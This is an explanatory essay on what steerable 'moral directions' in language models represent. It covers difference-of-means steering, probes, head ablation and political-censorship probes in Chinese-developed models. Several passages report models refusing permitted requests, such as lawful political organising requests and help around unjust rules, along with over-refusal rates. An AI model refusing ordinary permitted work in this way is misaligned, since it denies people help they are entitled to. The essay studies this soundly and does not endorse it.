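# What a steerable moral direction in a language model represents

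## How a moral direction is found and steered, and what is left open

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and these lists differ in a regular way between texts about wrong conduct and texts about acceptable conduct. The lists for sentences about mocking a crying child or stealing from a friend lie, on average, to one side of the lists for sentences about comforting the child or paying the friend back. The arrow from one side to the other is a moral direction. Researchers use it to measure where a new sentence falls. They can also change the model's moral judgments by adding the arrow to its internal numbers, or subtracting it, while the model runs. They cannot tell from either use what the direction represents. It may represent moral wrongness, or one of several things that tend to accompany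 wrongness in the texts and training that shaped the model.

### Hidden states and the two stages of training

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After every layer, each token has a list of numbers, which Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) call the hidden state in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Each layer revises this list, partly by adding information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the hidden state at the last token to predict the next word. The list usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space.

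Developers make a chatbot in two stages. First they train a network on an enormous amount of text, only to predict the next token, which produces a base model. A base model may answer a question or continue with more questions, since both occur in real text. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by giving it example answers to imitate, then rewarding the answers that human raters or an automated scorer prefer. Most of a chatbot's habit of declining certain requests comes from this stage, as does its usual manner. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) take post-training to make a helpful assistant the model's default persona, the character it speaks as when the prompt names no other.

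### The recipe

Most researchers find a direction by a method called difference of means. They collect two sets of items, one about wrong conduct and one about acceptable conduct (some studies use harmful and harmless requests instead). They run every item through the model and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. Then they average each set and subtract:

v = (mean state of the wrong items) − (mean state of the acceptable items)

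To read a new text, researchers take its hidden state h and compute the projection s = h · v / |v|, a single number that measures how far h lies along v. To steer the model, they replace h with h + αv as it runs. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way.

An invented model has hidden states with only two entries. Two wrong items give the states (2.5, 0) and (3.5, 2), and two acceptable items give (0.5, 2) and (1.5, 0). The means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, 0). The second entry varied within each set, but its average was the same in both, so the subtraction removed it. A new sentence has the state (2.6, 4). Its projection onto the direction is 2.6, which is above 2, the midpoint between the two sets' averages, so the sentence counts as wrong. Subtracting half of the direction moves the state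 to (1.6, 4), on the acceptable side, without changing the second entry. Adding the whole direction instead moves it to (4.6, 4), farther along the direction than either wrong item.

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to detect some property from hidden states. A projection with a cut-off at 2 is about the simplest possible probe.

The example also shows how the recipe can pick up differences unrelated to conduct. Suppose the second entry tracked sentence length, and the wrong sentences all happened to be long, so that their mean was (3, 4). The direction would then be (2, 3), with length making up more of it than conduct. Careful researchers therefore match their items. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they had another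 language model write matched stories from a shared setup, so that only the concept differed. The same concept paired with a different opposite can still give a different direction, so they treat the pair, rather than the concept's name, as what defines the direction.

Their data also show that a direction can classify well before there are enough stories to estimate it precisely. A direction built from eight stories on each side already separated new stories well, but two directions built from different sets of that size had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 (1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Directions built from separate halves of the full 1,000 stories had a cosine of 0.99.

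The method works on base models too. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to seven base models and their post-trained versions, with separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In all seven base models, each direction separated Reddit posts about its own concern from a baseline of ordinary social norms, though sometimes only slightly. Post-training had uneven effects, strengthening the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and weakening all five separations in Qwen2.5-7B.

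### From BERT to steered verdicts

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) found the first moral direction in a model of the modern type, the small early language model BERT. They gave the model questions such as "Should I lie?" and, rather than subtracting means, used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Scores along this direction correlated at 0.78 and 0.79 with the yes-or-no answers of two groups of people. The scores for "killing people" (−1.0) and "killing time" (0.4) were sensible, but "eating meat" scored −0.6, while the larger group of respondents put it at 0.8. The choice of verbs mattered a great deal, because randomly chosen verbs gave a direction with a moderate correlation or none. The researchers then used the scores to filter out candidate words while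 a second model, GPT-2, was writing, without changing the hidden states of either model.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined reading a model's internal representations with controlling them, and gave the practice its name. They warned that reading alone yields only a correlation, and one of their comparisons supports this. For a direction meant to capture how desirable a situation is, logistic regression gave the most accurate probe, but adding its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did well at both reading and control. Their immorality detector responded to threats against children, but also to the words "use the gun" in harmless passages. To control immoral behaviour in text-based games, they trained small add-on weights, a heavier intervention than adding a vector. The immorality score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama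 2 chatbot rose from 100.2 to 110.0 when they steered it in one direction and fell to 93.5 when they steered it in the other.

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, steered the moral verdicts of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they took the difference between the model's internal states on the two sentences and added it at the last token, without averaging across pairs. At the best steering strength, the number of verdicts that leaned permissive rose from 253 to 278. But only a fifth of the pairs shifted in the expected direction by more than the same steering shifted neutral sentences about weather or geography. Liga and Yu acknowledge that they chose the strength using the same pairs they reported, which makes the result look stronger.

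Averaged directions are still used. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) told models about a person's past good deeds or neutral ones and took the difference of means between the two conditions. Adding or subtracting this direction shifted the choice the model then made on that person's behalf, such as how much of an accidental credit to return. La Cava and Tagarelli also call this a moral direction, although it separates people's histories rather than the acts being judged.

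### What the arithmetic leaves open

In the example with two wrong and two acceptable items, the calculation used only the sorting of the items into two piles, not the meaning of the label "wrong". If the developer's rules forbid the conduct in the first pile, raters would mark down any answer endorsing it, and the model would refuse to help with it, then sorting by "forbidden", "disapproved of" or "refused" gives the same piles as sorting by "wrong". The means are therefore the same, and so is the direction, (2, 0). Four researchers could publish the same vector under four names, and each could show that it classifies new items well, as long as the four labels also coincide on those items.

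Matching the stories does not help with this, because it removes features that accompany wrongness by accident, such as length, but leaves those that always accompany it. More data does not help either, because a thousand items per side make the direction more stable whichever of the four names we give it. Real item sets rarely overlap perfectly, but a set of harmful and harmless requests given to a post-trained chatbot must come fairly close.

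*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes something similar outside morality, in vectors meant to capture reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another. The subtraction there should give roughly the difference between the answers "entailment" and "contradiction", which is a preference for one label over the other and contains no logic. The paper argues that this will happen in any two-way task where the model fails mostly on one class.

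For moral directions, the best evidence of the problem comes from Liga and colleagues, who compared moral pairs with pairs governed by other standards, such as inspecting a tent before a camping trip or forgetting it, and greeting a host or avoiding him. In each of 14 models, they computed one direction from the moral pairs and another from the rest, and the cosine between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the non-moral direction also raised the models' evaluations of moral phrases, and even of phrases in which nobody does anything, such as a harvest after steady rain. Much of what a moral direction represents may therefore be valence, meaning goodness or badness in general. The models also represent which standard is at stake, and the researchers could isolate a direction for it. Adding that direction made the models more likely to call a matter moral, but it lowered evaluations of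 every kind. These models had at most 14 billion parameters and completed short phrases without the chat format, so a large chatbot in conversation might be organised differently.

Steering with a direction, like reading it, does not settle what the direction represents. If subtracting it makes a model call theft acceptable, then the direction affects the verdict, but it may not represent wrongness. The model might also call theft acceptable if it had lost a signal for "against the rules", or a prediction of a low score or of its own refusal.

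A steering effect also doesn't identify the vector that produced it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that adding a small multiple α of a vector v to the hidden state changes the model's output by approximately αJv, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each entry of the hidden state. If another vector w has no effect on the output, so that Jw = 0, then v and v + w steer identically. In the toy model, if the output depended only on the first entry, (2, 0) and (2, 5) would have the same effect. The paper also reports experiments on traits such as politeness and sentiment, in which vectors from two different methods had nearly the same effect even when they pointed in partly opposed directions. These experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra, because opposed vectors should have the same effect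 only if neither has much effect, and the comparison would come out near zero in that case too. Even if a researcher could prove that only one vector was responsible, it would still be unclear what to call it.

To choose a name takes cases in which the labels disagree, together with some account of what makes a direction about one thing and not another. The candidates are these:

- The direction represents moral wrongness, so that a high reading on a blameless act would be a mistake.
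- It represents the developer's norms, the rules on what the model may say or do that its maker intends it to follow, whatever their moral merit.
- It predicts the trainer's disapproval, the low score that raters or an automated scorer would in fact give, and so resembles the "value axis" that Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, built by the same recipe from a guessing game with positive and negative feedback.
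- It forecasts the model's own refusal, the "no" that is about to appear in the answer.
- It records what the current persona prefers, as Gilg and colleagues argue for a "preference vector" whose ranking of harmful and benign tasks reversed when they had a model play an evil character.

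## The view that it represents moral wrongness

The simplest answer is that the moral direction represents moral wrongness. People often condemn theft and cruelty in writing, and a model predicts such sentences better if it tracks which acts are wrong. On this view, the model uses the moral direction to do so. For the view to be correct, the direction must separate wrong acts from acceptable ones, rather than only marking morality as a topic. It must also respond more to moral matters than to other things people approve or disapprove of, such as manners and planning, because a direction that separated good from bad on every subject would represent valence instead.

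"Wrong" could mean actually morally wrong, or only what people call wrong. We cannot separate these meanings using the studies below, because people or other language models supplied all the labels. The difference matters more for the later question of what makes a direction represent one thing rather than another.

### Evidence that models represent moral concerns

Much of the case rests on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that says moral judgment draws on distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues built a direction for each of these five from about 200 one-sentence scenarios. They started with a published set that psychologists use, had a language model write more in the same style, and had human experts review the additions. From these they subtracted a contrasting set, in the same format, that describes breaches of ordinary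 convention. Both sets describe someone breaking a rule, so the subtraction should largely cancel out rule-breaking as such.

In every base model, these directions separated Reddit posts about each concern from the baseline, but the differences were modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations across the 35 combinations of model and concern. People had sorted the posts by moral concern, and the models received only the text. Separation was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where a randomly chosen post about a concern still outscored a randomly chosen baseline post only about 66% of the time (guessing would give 50%). These figures come from each model's best layer, which the researchers picked from the layers where the direction pointed the expected way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers before post-training and in 4% afterward.

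Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect moral answers by adding or subtracting each one while the models filled in a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for the matching concern rose and fell in nearly a straight line with the amount added or subtracted. The models' general knowledge stayed mostly intact, with test scores falling by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. The count of 68 somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they searched every layer and kept the one with the steepest well-fitting line. Some effects were also small. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the authority direction changed the authority score less than a fifth as much as the care direction changed the care score.

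The results might reflect valence instead of moral wrongness. The researchers ran the scenarios through a sentiment scorer and found no shared negative tone. The loyalty scenarios scored more positive than the breaches of convention, and the authority scenarios scored more negative. But a sentiment scorer rates wording, and a cheerfully worded sentence can describe something terrible, so this result doesn't rule out valence. Moral breaches also tend to be more serious than breaches of convention, so a direction for seriousness might pass the same tests.

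Moral foundations theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues found that the models only partly matched this grouping. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, but fairness lay closer to authority than to care in 12 of them. This is only weak evidence against the view that the direction represents moral wrongness, because the grouping is not consistent across human cultures either.

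The base models are the most useful part of this evidence because nobody had yet trained them on a developer's rules or on raters' scores, so whatever moral structure they have must come from predicting text. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined that structure in three OLMo base models from the research lab Ai2. For each of six concerns (the same five, plus liberty), the study trained a probe on 32 pairs of sentences to tell a moral sentence from a matched neutral one, and used the probe's weights as the direction for that concern.

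The cosines between these six directions would be close to 1 if the model had one all-purpose moral detector, and close to 0 if it handled each concern separately. In the 1-billion-parameter model the average cosine was 0.26, so the directions were distinct but had something in common. Six comparison directions, built the same way for properties such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality, had an average cosine of only 0.013.

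In copies of the same model saved early in its training, the average cosine started at 0.06, when the probes did no better than chance. It rose to a peak of 0.34 by step 5,000, when the probes' accuracy had reached 97%, and then declined gradually to 0.29 by step 36,000 as the six directions grew slightly more distinct.

The comparison with tense and grammaticality is weaker than the numbers suggest. Those properties have nothing obvious in common, so there was little for a shared component to capture, and six related topics with no moral content might also have beaten them. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged as well. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and names the control that would address it, a set of directions for emotional but non-moral content, but did not run it. The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used. In the 7-billion-parameter model, directions for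 the same concern built from two different datasets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for *different* concerns built from one dataset averaged about 0.41. (One of the two datasets had only five scenarios per concern, which accounts for some of this.)

A more basic problem is that these directions separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so a high reading might mean only that a sentence is about morality, not that it describes something wrong. The tests of whether the model uses these directions are also preliminary and include no comparison with random directions.

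Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, contrasted good conduct with bad directly. They had a language model write situations with two endings, such as volunteering at an animal shelter out of compassion and ignoring the animals out of apathy. For each of the five concerns, they subtracted the mean hidden state of the vice endings from that of the virtue endings at layer 17 of a Llama 3.1 model. They call these differences moral vectors. Because the vectors point from vice to virtue, adding one should improve the model's conduct.

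Steering mostly had the expected effect. Adding the care vector at full strength raised the share of continuations that GPT-5 judged virtuous from 65% to 92%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 20%. For fairness, the share rose from 36% to 76%, but for loyalty it rose only from 58% to 61%. The paper reports that virtuous responses passed 85% across the five concerns, but its breakdown shows this for only three.

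Hu and colleagues then used the vectors to control refusals. A probe estimated how likely a request was to involve each kind of vice, and when the estimate passed 0.2, the system added the matching vector, more strongly for higher estimates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of harmful requests to 19.66% and the refusal rate for harmful-looking but harmless requests to 2.00%. Unlike the ordinary model, the steered model refused to write a sales pitch for mixing bleach and vinegar, but did explain where to take a sick dog to be put down.

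The drop in wrongful refusals is the more informative result, because vectors that only represented refusal should have increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The system adds a vector only when the probe fires, so the drop must come from harmless requests where it added a vector and the model then answered. This fits a direction for something like harm or wrongness better than one for refusal, although work on a separate harmfulness direction provides clearer evidence. The exact rates may be a little optimistic, since the threshold of 0.2 is also the one that gave the best scores on these two benchmarks.

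But some of the steered text looks like plain negativity. With the sanctity vector subtracted, the model continued a sentence about visiting a historic temple with "I was disgusted by its stench", though nobody in the sentence has done anything wrong. Hu and colleagues also tried to read the vectors' meaning by feeding them back into the model and asking for the most relevant moral keyword or ethical principle. The model answered "Justice" for both the fairness vector and the authority vector. Because the question asked for a moral term, the answers cannot show that the vectors represent anything moral.

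### Moral verdicts set against other verdicts

These three studies leave a gap. Yu and colleagues compared moral breaches with conventional ones, but not with good conduct. Hu and colleagues did compare virtue with vice, but they didn't test good and bad performance in a non-moral field, so a vector built from careful and careless gardening might have improved the model's continuations too. To find out, researchers need good and bad versions of both moral acts and acts that people judge by other standards.

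Liga and colleagues built such a set from pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, with one version better than the other. The moral pairs concern matters such as harm, honesty and fairness, while others concern prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence. For example, one pair contrasts trimming the hedges of a historic mansion with hacking at them, and another contrasts verifying a surprising statistic before citing it with trusting it. A further group describes things that turn out well or badly, where nobody's conduct is at issue.

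Five annotators, who did not know what the researchers expected, rated 242 pairs. They said which version was better and scored from 0 to 3 how much the difference was a matter of each standard. The researchers kept 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 were judged by another standard and 40 were descriptive. The average morality score was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs judged by other standards, so people do see the two groups as different.

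The researchers ran every pair through 14 models twice, with and without the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. They scored each answer as the total probability of 14 favourable next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 unfavourable ones. The difference in score between the two items in a pair measures how much more favourably the model rates the better one.

They then looked for the parts of the model that produce this preference, concentrating on attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. They ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the run on the better phrase, and measured how much the score changed. As an invented example, suppose "mocking a crying child" scores −0.3, and copying in one head's output from "comforting a crying child" raises the score to −0.2. That head's effect is 0.1. If the effects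 of all the heads add up to 2, ignoring signs, its share is 5%. Shares allow a fair comparison between pairs with large overall effects and pairs with small ones.

For each model, Liga and colleagues tested the ten strongest candidates for moral heads. They had identified these earlier, using other pairs, by looking for heads that had a larger effect on moral phrases than on neutral ones. That search shows how misleading a comparison with neutral phrases can be. In one small Llama model, 442 of 512 heads counted as more moral than neutral. The average effect of a head was 2.25 times as large on moral phrases as on neutral ones, but only 1.03 times as large as on phrases about other norms with the same surrounding wording.

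On the new pairs, the ten heads accounted for about the same share of the effect for moral verdicts as for verdicts of taste or prudence. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs. The researchers had decided in advance that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would be too close to 1 to count as specifically moral. When the prompt included "morally" but left out the two example sentences that otherwise came first, the ratio was 1.12. Replacing "morally" with "socially" in that version still gave 1.08.

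Removing the ten heads led to the same conclusion. The figures below are medians over the 14 models. Removing ten random heads usually caused a loss of only a few per cent.

| End of the prompt | Preference lost, moral pairs | Preference lost, other norms |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally", after example sentences | 23% | 28% |
| "is", after example sentences | 18% | 21% |
| "is", with nothing before the phrase | 24% | 22% |
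| A plain question asking whether it is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| "is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| A choice between two lettered options | 24% | 21% |

The heads also affect verdicts on sentences the researchers didn't write. Liga and colleagues tested them on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments written by others. Removing the ten heads shrank the gap in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, while removing random heads shrank it by only 1 to 3%. Moral verdicts therefore depend on these heads, but the other verdicts do too.

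The ten heads respond even when there is no conduct to judge, and much of their apparent sensitivity to norms was sensitivity to people. Their share was about a fifth larger for verdicts on prudence, taste and the like than for the descriptive phrases, but those phrases were all about things, such as a harvest. The researchers therefore wrote 58 more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. Without the word "morally", the heads' share was the same for a lost raffle as for a rude guest. With it, their share for the new pairs was halfway between their shares for things and for judged acts.

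A direction built without any moral pairs also moves moral verdicts. When added three quarters of the way through the model, it raised the evaluation of both versions of a pair by 40 to 240% of the normal difference between them. This happened for moral, non-moral and descriptive pairs, with and without the word "morally", in all 14 models. If a direction learned from hedges and statistics raises verdicts on cruelty, raising those verdicts is weak evidence that a direction represents wrongness.

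Liga and colleagues also checked supposedly moral features from sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a hidden state into a few "features" from a large learned set. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it. In all 14 sets they examined, the features that had looked moral responded mainly to the word "morally". When the prompt ended with that word, they were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its previous level. A search for moral features using prompts that end in "morally" would therefore have mostly found features that respond to the prompt's wording.

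This test has limits besides the modest size of the models. The score depends on words like "good" and "wrong", so the shared heads might partly serve to put evaluations into words. When the models chose between lettered options instead, only about half of them were damaged more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of 20 random sets. Choices that involve no evaluative words might therefore also use other machinery, possibly more specific to morality. The researchers did not find any, but they did not search for new heads in that setting.

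### The part that is specifically moral

A defender of the view can point to other results in the same study, which show that the models can distinguish moral matters from other kinds. Given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", each of the 14 models, including the smallest Llama, put the most probability on the standard the annotators had chosen for 81 to 92% of the prompts. Guessing among the five standards would give 20%.

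The models also encode this information when not prompted for it, and it affects their verdicts a little. In the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues estimated which direction at a given layer pushes the model towards words like "morality" and "ethics". Removing that direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, lowered the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11%. In seven of the eight models, the preference in other pairs fell by about half as much or not at all. The researchers derived the direction from the vocabulary, not from their pairs, so they could not have tuned it to give this result. In four Llama models, removing the neurons that best distinguished moral from other pairs lowered the preference by a similar amount, 5 to 9%, but only when the word "morally" was absent.

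A few per cent may be an underestimate, because removing one direction at one layer probably leaves other copies of the information in place. Information about which standard applies is spread widely through these models. A classifier could read it with 83% accuracy from the output of either ten random heads or the ten heads that had looked moral. This is a reason to expect the true figure to be somewhat higher, but it doesn't show that it is.

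The other worry is that "moral" here just means certain topics, such as children and stealing. To separate the standard from the topic, the researchers wrote twins, which are pairs of scenarios that describe the same lapse but differ in who bears the consequence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the original pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time, so the models represent more than the topic. The models' verdicts sometimes reflected the difference too. Their preference for the better version was stronger for the moral twin in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and weaker in none.

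The neurons did worse on this test. Removing them weakened the verdicts on both twins about equally, which suggests that they respond more to the danger itself than to whether it threatens someone else. So the models make a properly moral distinction in what they represent, and often in how severely they judge, but the components that researchers have isolated explain little of the difference in severity.

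How much of the original view still holds depends partly on what counts as representing wrongness. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate system for moral judgment or apply a general capacity for evaluation to moral matters. If the general account is right, one could argue that representing an act as wrong is just representing it as bad and as a moral matter. These models do both, and the two representations interact slightly. On that reading, the models may well represent wrongness.

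It would not follow that the moral direction does. When both piles in the recipe concern moral matters, the subtraction removes the fact that they are moral, because both piles share it, just as it removed the second entry in the example with two-number hidden states. This leaves mostly the general evaluation, good or bad, plus whatever small amount the moral category adds to it. Such a direction should also give a high reading for a badly cut hedge or a lost raffle, so anyone using it to detect wrongdoing would need a separate reading of whether the matter is moral.

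## The view that it represents the developer's norms

A high reading on the moral direction might mean that the model's developer forbids the conduct, whether or not the conduct is wrong. This view is easy to confuse with the claim that the developer's training shaped what the model treats as wrong.

A model's values could come entirely from its developer without containing any representation of the developer. Similarly, someone with strict parents may grow up to find wasting food shameful. The parents caused this attitude, but it is about the waste, and it would survive the parents changing their minds. By contrast, a guest who finishes every plate because the host insists is thinking about the host's rule, and would stop if the host relaxed it.

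The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel drew a similar distinction in 1983, in work that Liga and colleagues cite. Breaches of morality seem wrong to people whether or not an authority forbids them, while breaches of convention seem wrong only if an authority does. If the direction represents the developer's norms, its readings should depend on authority as judgments about convention do. The reading for the same act should fall when the model is told that its developer now allows it.

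There is good evidence that a developer's written norms can shape a model's behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama base model on invented documents, each about a different specification of how the model should behave. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained them by attachment to American culture. Both copies then received the same examples of the preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The affordability copy favoured cheaper art and transport, while the American culture copy endorsed more pro-American political opinions. Because the documents discussed the specification itself, the models could have learned a value, a fact about what their maker wanted, or both. The researchers report only behaviour, which cannot distinguish these possibilities.

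The effects of this kind of shaping may not last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Still, finished models differ by developer. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI ranked competing values differently across more than 300,000 queries.

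### The same request in a different city

To test the claim about content, researchers need conduct that a developer restricts but that is not immoral. Political censorship in Chinese models provides examples, such as asking what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Chinese regulations require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, but developers apply this rule differently. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts on censored topics, while DeepSeek's R1 showed a strong pattern of censorship.

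The best behavioural evidence comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, each set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The requests came in groups of three that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in the invented place.

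Moving a petition from Atlanta to Beijing does not make it immoral, so moral wrongness cannot easily explain this gap. A simple dislike of dissent cannot easily explain it either, because even among requests that supported the government, the Chinese models refused 24% of those to express an opinion and 54% of those to organise people. This resembles the finding in research on Chinese censorship that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

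But the models could behave this way without representing a rule of their developer's. They might treat organising in China as dangerous for the user, although that fits less well with the refusals to help the government's supporters. Four American models also refused more often when the setting was China (23%, against 0% abroad), and their developers presumably have no rule singling out Chinese politics. When Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and abroad was 42 points smaller, which is odd if a rule about Chinese politics caused the gap. The models gave more evasive answers in Chinese, but the difference between the languages remained when these were counted as refusals.

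Even if refusals do follow a rule, it may not matter to the model whose rule it is. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help in getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules made by 19 kinds of authority, including landlords, clubs and housing associations, and found that models refuse such requests too. A direction for "against the rules" would therefore be a rival to one for "against my developer's rules". (A developer could also have a rule against helping people break rules, in which case both would give a high reading.)

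### What a probe for political sensitivity detects

The view is about what a model's hidden states represent, not about behavior such as refusals. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) examined hidden states in nine models from five developers. The main set had 24 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, each matched with a question on a less sensitive subject. Probes trained to separate the two groups reached 100% accuracy in all nine models at every layer tested.

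This result means almost nothing, because Frank's probes also scored 100% at separating food from technology, and in Qwen3-8B they scored 100% at nearly every layer after Frank shuffled the labels at random. A straight line can split three points in a plane into any two groups, provided the points are not in a line. A probe in 4,096 dimensions can likewise split 48 questions into any two groups, because there are far more dimensions than questions.

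A more useful test is to train the probe on five subjects and try it on the sixth. Accuracy was between 94% and 100% in the eight models Frank tested this way, whereas probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50% on unseen questions. The models therefore represent something that the sensitive subjects share. These figures are inflated, because Frank chose the best layer after testing and some subjects had only two test questions. Accuracy averaged over a fixed band of middle layers was 79% for GLM-4-9B and 83% for Phi-4-mini.

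The shared property need not be a restriction. A probe that picked up Chinese politics in general would do well on a new subject too. Frank also collected 32 answers in Chinese from each of four models, and the accuracy of the probe had little to do with how the model answered:

| Model | Developer | Probe accuracy on a new subject | Most common kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 99% | propaganda (94%) |
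| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 94% | propaganda (78%) |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 95% | accurate (88%) |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 99% | evasive (59%) |

Phi-4-mini is the most telling case because its probe is as accurate as Qwen's, although Microsoft presumably gave the model no rule about the Chinese Communist Party. If Phi's probe can be this accurate without detecting a developer's rule, the accuracy of Qwen's probe is not evidence that it detects one.

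One of Frank's results does suggest that training under a rule affects the direction. When Frank recomputed the political direction from random resamples of the questions, it hardly changed in Qwen3-8B, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.95 in the later layers. The similarity was only 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi and 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM-4, which mostly answers accurately. Censorship training could explain why the direction is better defined in Qwen3-8B, which censors, but so could a larger share of Chinese political writing in its training text.

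### One prohibition or many separate rules

If a model had a single direction for "my developer forbids this", it should respond both to censored politics and to ordinary harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Call this direction f. Subtracting the matched questions from the censored ones should give f plus a part for politics, p. Subtracting harmless requests from harmful ones should give f plus a part for harm, h:

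political direction = f + p

harm direction = f + h

If f, p and h are equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5. Frank found cosines of about 0.05 in models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft, using 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests for the harm direction. This is strong evidence against a large common component, but it does not rule out a small one. If p and h are still at right angles, f could be about 22% as long as either direction. It could be larger if p and h pointed in partly opposite ways, because that would lower the cosine.

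The evidence is also narrower than its coverage of three developers suggests. If Microsoft has no rule about Chinese politics, we would expect separate directions in its model whether or not the model has a direction for forbidden things. The same is true of a fifth model, Yi-1.5-9B, which had separate directions but refused none of the political questions in English. That leaves one model from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek as evidence.

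In Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, the cosine was 0.93 in the early layers, but there are several reasons to doubt that this reflects a single direction for everything the developer forbids. The cosine fell to about 0.2 in later layers and then to roughly zero. When Frank used a broader set of political questions, the early value was 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. GLM-4 also had the strongest overlap but was among the models that censored least, giving mostly accurate answers. The overlap could come from a feature that the narrow question set shares with harmful requests, such as an association with violence.

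Small samples can badly mislead in this kind of work. Frank first estimated the cosine in Yi at 0.83 using eight pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but it was 0.06 with 120 pairs.

A defender of the view could drop the claim that a single direction represents all the developer's rules and say that each rule has its own. People can know about speed limits and parking restrictions without first classing both as "things the legislature forbids", and a model could likewise store a developer's rules separately. Frank's cosines are compatible with this. The harm direction would then represent one of the developer's rules, and the political direction another.

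In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found features that look like separate rules. Their tool learns a shared set of features for two models and sets aside some that only one model can use. Qwen3-8B had a feature for the Chinese Communist Party's line, and GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, had one for refusing on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

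The same study shows why such features are weak evidence that a model represents rules. Llama-3.1-8B had a feature for American exceptionalism, and Meta is very unlikely to have a rule requiring it. Ordinary training text can apparently produce this kind of political slant. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from, and they were looking for concerning ones. They also found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that made it identify itself as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI, so the model does represent its maker in some form. If it represented the copyright rule as OpenAI's rule, we would expect the copyright feature to be connected to this one, but they did not test this.

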